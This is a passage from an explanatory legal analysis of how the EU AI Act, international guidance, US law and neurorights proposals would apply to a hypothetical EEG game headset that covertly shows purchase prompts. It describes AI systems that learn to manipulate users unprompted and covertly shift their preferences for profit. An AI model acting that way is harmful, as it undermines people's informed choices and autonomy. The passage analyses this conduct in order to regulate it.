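The company need not have intended any of this. Elizalde Carranza notes that some systems can learn to manipulate by themselves, and that the effect is what counts. This matters for the headset because its makers asked only for sales. Regulators also don't have to prove that a particular player's decision changed, only that the system is capable of undermining informed decisions.

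The Act exempts military systems, research before a product reaches the market, and personal, non-professional use. The ban should also not affect lawful medical treatment, particularly when the patient has given informed consent. An implant for depression would usually fall under this exception, but it is less clear that an implant that had learned to suppress one of its user's ambitions without consent would.

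Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany the Act's articles, mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of the subliminal influence covered by the ban. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban add "dream-hacking and brain spyware" to the list of possible techniques. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

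The guidelines' main example is a game played with headgear that detects brain activity, in which the AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details. Santalu, in *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*, doubts that the ban, which concerns AI that distorts behaviour, would apply. The Commission was probably thinking of a study in which hackers could learn which brain signals went with which finger movements and so guess a password as someone typed it. Santalu compares this to secretly logging keystrokes, which is a serious breach of security but doesn't distort the victim's behaviour, because they were going to type the password anyway. Elizalde Carranza likewise objects that the example is about reading the brain rather than altering behaviour.

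Elizalde Carranza, drawing on work by Bublitz and colleagues, argues that the ban can apply to devices that stimulate the brain but not to those that only record it. The headset records the brain, then influences the player through plainly visible pictures. These are hard to call subliminal, although the player can't tell why a jacket appeared at that moment. A regulator would probably have a stronger case arguing that the selection is manipulative, or that "personalised content" is a deceptive description of it. The company could reply that Recital 29 does not treat ordinary advertising as manipulative in itself.

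### Whether slow adaptation causes significant harm

Harm would be easy to establish if the headset drove players into debt within a week, but harder if it led them to spend an extra €30 a month. According to Elizalde Carranza, the assessment considers how severe, long-lasting and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether effects accumulate. The last factor helps the regulator's case, because €30 a month is €360 a year. The Act also covers harm to groups, and 100,000 players would together spend an extra €36 million a year. It is uncertain whether small losses to many people amount to significant harm under Article 5.

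The condition about distorted behaviour is also a problem because it leaves out minor influences. A single well-timed picture of a jacket hardly impairs anyone's judgement. A year of such pictures might, but the regulator would have to persuade a court to judge the year as a whole. The regulator would also need to know what players would have bought otherwise. The company could find out by switching the software off for a random group of players, but it has little reason to do so. If it never ran this test, it might even argue in its defence that it could not have foreseen the harm.

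A change in preferences alone is even less likely to meet the threshold. The recognised kinds of harm are physical, psychological, financial, economic and societal. If the headset made players fonder of one brand but they spent no more and felt fine, they would lose some control over their tastes, but that loss is not on the list. Article 5 therefore protects autonomy mainly when losing it leads to some other harm. Everyday co-adaptation is further from the threshold than the headset. In the forearm experiment in Washington, a decoder setting made people work harder but did not lead them to a harmful decision.

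Under the guidelines, such questions are assessed case by case, and the Italian legal site BioDiritto notes that many uses resembling a banned practice may fall outside the ban because they lack one required element. Other EU laws might then apply. The audiovisual media directive bans subliminal techniques in advertising, and the unfair commercial practices directive covers selling methods that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Neither requires significant harm. The unfair commercial practices directive seems to suit the headset better, since the pictures are visible and a game may not count as an audiovisual media service.

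### Reading a player's interest

The AI Act separately regulates what the headset infers from the EEG. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere. According to Santalu, the guidelines count interest and attention as emotions, and using EEG to measure how consumers feel about a brand could qualify as emotion recognition. The company could therefore sell its headset for use at home but would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

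It has some time to do so, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744. The rules for the category that includes emotion recognition now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The ban on manipulative AI has already applied since 2 February 2025. The amendment also bans AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, but neither ban affects the headset.

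Even after 2027, the company might argue that its software falls outside these rules because it detects only fatigue, which counts as a physical state and not an emotion. But Santalu points out that tired people also pay less attention, and the same EEG signal could be described as showing either fatigue or low attention. Players may also buy more when they are tired.

### Advice from UNESCO, the EU's ethics group and the UN

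Three recent international documents deal with the brain more directly than the AI Act does, but none of them is binding. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025 (UNESCO gives the date as 11 November). UNESCO calls it the first global standard-setting instrument in the field and argues that a global standard is necessary because data used to infer mental states can cross borders in milliseconds.

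The Recommendation addresses both kinds of problem. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) reports that the Recommendation asks states to set up legal and ethical frameworks for monitoring neurotechnology. It also promotes freedom of thought, meaning that people keep control over their minds and bodies, and holds developers, researchers and users accountable for what they do. Its consumer rules, which come closest to describing the headset, cover manipulative recommender systems, nudging, neuromarketing and marketing to people while they sleep, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. But the Recommendation can stop the company only if a government turns it into law.

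The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on 8 September 2026. The statement, *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), argues that systems combining AI with neurotechnology differ from other digital systems because they may infer hidden mental states, personalise their influence and "shape cognition through continuous feedback loops". It acknowledges that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed and recommends rules proportionate to both present abilities and plausible future ones.

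The statement mainly argues that governments should look beyond single devices and individual privacy to what it calls infrastructures (the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that together collect and reuse brain data). This might matter because the headset's maker, for example, could train a model on the recordings of 100,000 players, learn which pictures work on which kinds of people, and license the model to a shopping app. The app's customers would never have worn a headset, so privacy rules on their own brain data would not help them.

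*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026) lists the group's five recommendations. The group wants EU data law to define and better protect neural data and the inferences that companies draw from them. It asks for responsible development of "brain foundation models", AI models trained on large collections of brain recordings, and for public bodies able to govern the field. It wants people protected from "disproportionate control" when others use these data in decisions with serious consequences, though this protection might not cover a few extra purchases. The group also recommends reviewing whether existing EU law is fit for neuro-AI. This may be the recommendation most relevant to the headset, because the review could examine the gap between slow influence and significant harm.

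The UN Secretary-General's report is narrower, covering only the use of neurotechnology in justice systems. It is dated 27 August 2026, and a senior UN human rights official presented it to the General Assembly on 15 October. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes the report's ten recommendations to states, which include a ban on compulsory or coercive uses such as brain-based lie detection, software that claims to read thoughts or memories, and neuromodulation (changing brain activity with a device). Any other use in justice settings would require consent that the person can withdraw and access to an independent lawyer.

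This ban would prevent a court from ordering an offender to accept a behaviour-changing stimulator, but it does not cover marketing. Under the report's broader recommendations on data, states would limit the sale and reuse of neural data and press companies to check how their products affect human rights. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the report also warns that prosecutors could use recordings from a consumer device as evidence. That would be a second risk for the headset's players, unrelated to what they buy.

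### What US law can do about covert influence

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. In *Neurofeedback* (2024), Furnari, Park, Yaffe and Hampson examine whether existing US law could prevent companies and political campaigns from abusing brain training. They identify three features that make neurofeedback open to abuse. It is precise enough to change people's liking for some faces and not others. It can be covert, because people may not know what they are learning or even that they are being trained. Some of its effects also last for months or keep growing after training ends.

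The evidence for persistence is weaker than for the other two, at least for preferences. The lasting effects that Furnari and colleagues cite concern brain activity and clinical symptoms. They write that preference changes may last for months, but the experiment on faces measured ratings only on the day training ended. They add that large-scale abuse would require cheap, portable equipment. The EEG-based estimate of amygdala activity, which is now the basis of an FDA-approved therapy for PTSD, is a step towards such equipment.

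US courts recognise a right to be free from government manipulation of one's thoughts. Some courts describe it as freedom from "unwanted interference", and others as freedom from mind "control", which is much harder to prove. Because the right applies to the government and the headset's maker is a private company, its customers would have to rely on other laws.

The most promising is the ban on unfair and deceptive commercial practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under this test, unlike Article 5, small losses can clearly add up to a substantial injury. The FTC ordered Epic Games to pay $245 million because its game Fortnite made accidental purchases too easy. Players of the headset game could hardly avoid an influence they didn't know about,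 and the vague words "personalised content" might also count as deceptive.

Unlike Fortnite's players, who got things they didn't want, the headset's players want what they get. Furnari and colleagues see this as a major obstacle, because it is hard to prove injury to a satisfied customer. They note that the FTC acted against Office Depot for misleading customers about how it chose which software to recommend, even though the software met the customers' needs. That precedent would help only if the headset company had misled players about its recommendations. Satisfied players are also unlikely to complain, so the FTC might never hear of the problem.

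The doctrine of undue influence might also apply. It allows courts to cancel an agreement that someone obtained through unfair persuasion, but only if the persuader dominated the other person or had a relationship of trust with them. In one California case, school officials pressed a teacher to resign after he had gone 40 hours without sleep in police custody. A cheerful player at home is in a very different situation. Some legal scholars argue that large platforms owe their users the same loyalty as a lawyer owes a client. If so, the law would presume undue influence whenever a platform profited from a deal with a user. Furnari and colleagues suggest dropping the relationship requirement when the influence comes through technology and is extraordinarily strong. The headset's influence is weak but constant, so the doctrine might not cover it even then.

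Legislators could instead require disclosure, as they do for political advertising. But US rules on political disclaimers mostly cover paid election advertising, so a group that paid the headset company to shift players' views on crime could often avoid the rules by not mentioning a candidate. People also overlook disclaimers. In one study, only about 10% of participants noticed that an article on a news site was sponsored. Knowing about brain training may not help someone resist it either, and warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased AI assistant. If disclosure made no difference, a label on the headset would protect the company more than the player. Furnari and colleagues propose repeating the experiment on faces with three groups, telling one its purpose before training, one afterwards and one not at all.

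### Neural-data laws in US states and Chile

Several US states have passed laws about neural data, starting with Colorado and California in 2024, followed by Montana and Connecticut in 2025. These laws add neural data to existing privacy laws, so they regulate what companies do with the data, not how a product changes its user. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify people. The headset uses neural data to predict what a player will buy, so its maker could argue that the law does not apply. In California, players could tell the company to limit its use of their data, but they would first have to realise that it was using the data for sales. In September 2025, three senators introduced a federal bill, the MIND Act, that would direct the FTC to study how to protect neural data.

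Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution. The amendment requires technological development to respect people's physical and psychological integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity as well as the information that comes from it. In principle, this wording covers influence on the brain. In August 2023, the country's Supreme Court applied it to an EEG headset made by the US company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought one and objected to the company storing his recordings. The court ordered Emotiv to delete them and told the authorities to review the device. Because the dispute was about stored data, the ruling gives little indication of how the court would treat a headset that changed what its owner wanted.

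### Whether people need new rights over their minds

Chile's amendment grew out of a campaign for "neurorights", new human rights to protect the mind. Yuste and colleagues were among those who called for them in 2017. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, has promoted five: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement and protection from bias. Of these, the rights to personal identity and free will concern influence on the brain.

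Supporters of an explicit right argue that existing treaties leave gaps. *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) examines these gaps. Most human rights law predates devices that can alter brain activity with any precision. In 1942, US Supreme Court Justice Frank Murphy wrote that even the most tyrannical government was "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". Courts that shared this assumption had no reason to work out what freedom of thought protects people from. An explicit right would give courts a specific provision to apply, as it did in Chile.

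Critics reply that the necessary rights already exist. *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, a 2025 audit, examines the risks under familiar headings, including privacy, freedom of thought, and mental and bodily integrity. Courts have also applied existing rights to brain technology. Police in India have used EEG tests on suspects since the 2000s. Inside BCI reports that in 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled against forcing people to take a related test, because this breached their protection against self-incrimination. Even in Chile, the court relied partly on the general right to privacy.

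Elizalde Carranza argues that new rights may be unnecessary because the AI Act may reduce many of the risks, and cites a 2024 report in which, on Elizalde Carranza's reading, the UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee found no evident need for them. Elizalde Carranza also notes that the Neurorights Foundation has removed a call for new human rights from its website. The two sides have moved closer, as Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* now emphasises clarifying and interpreting international law, though it still mentions closing gaps.

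In the case of the headset, both sides seem to expect too much from their preferred solution. The AI Act might not cover the headset, because the harm might not be significant enough. A right to free will would not settle the matter, because a court would still have to decide how much influence is too much. Human rights also primarily bind governments, which would then have to write the rules for companies.

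Regulating particular features of a product would be more practical than regulating the size of its effect. Legislators could ban companies from training sales software on brain responses. This rule would apply to the headset from its first day on the market, and nobody would have to measure what players would otherwise have bought. But it would need an exception for a paralysed person who asks a BCI to learn which clothes they like and order them.
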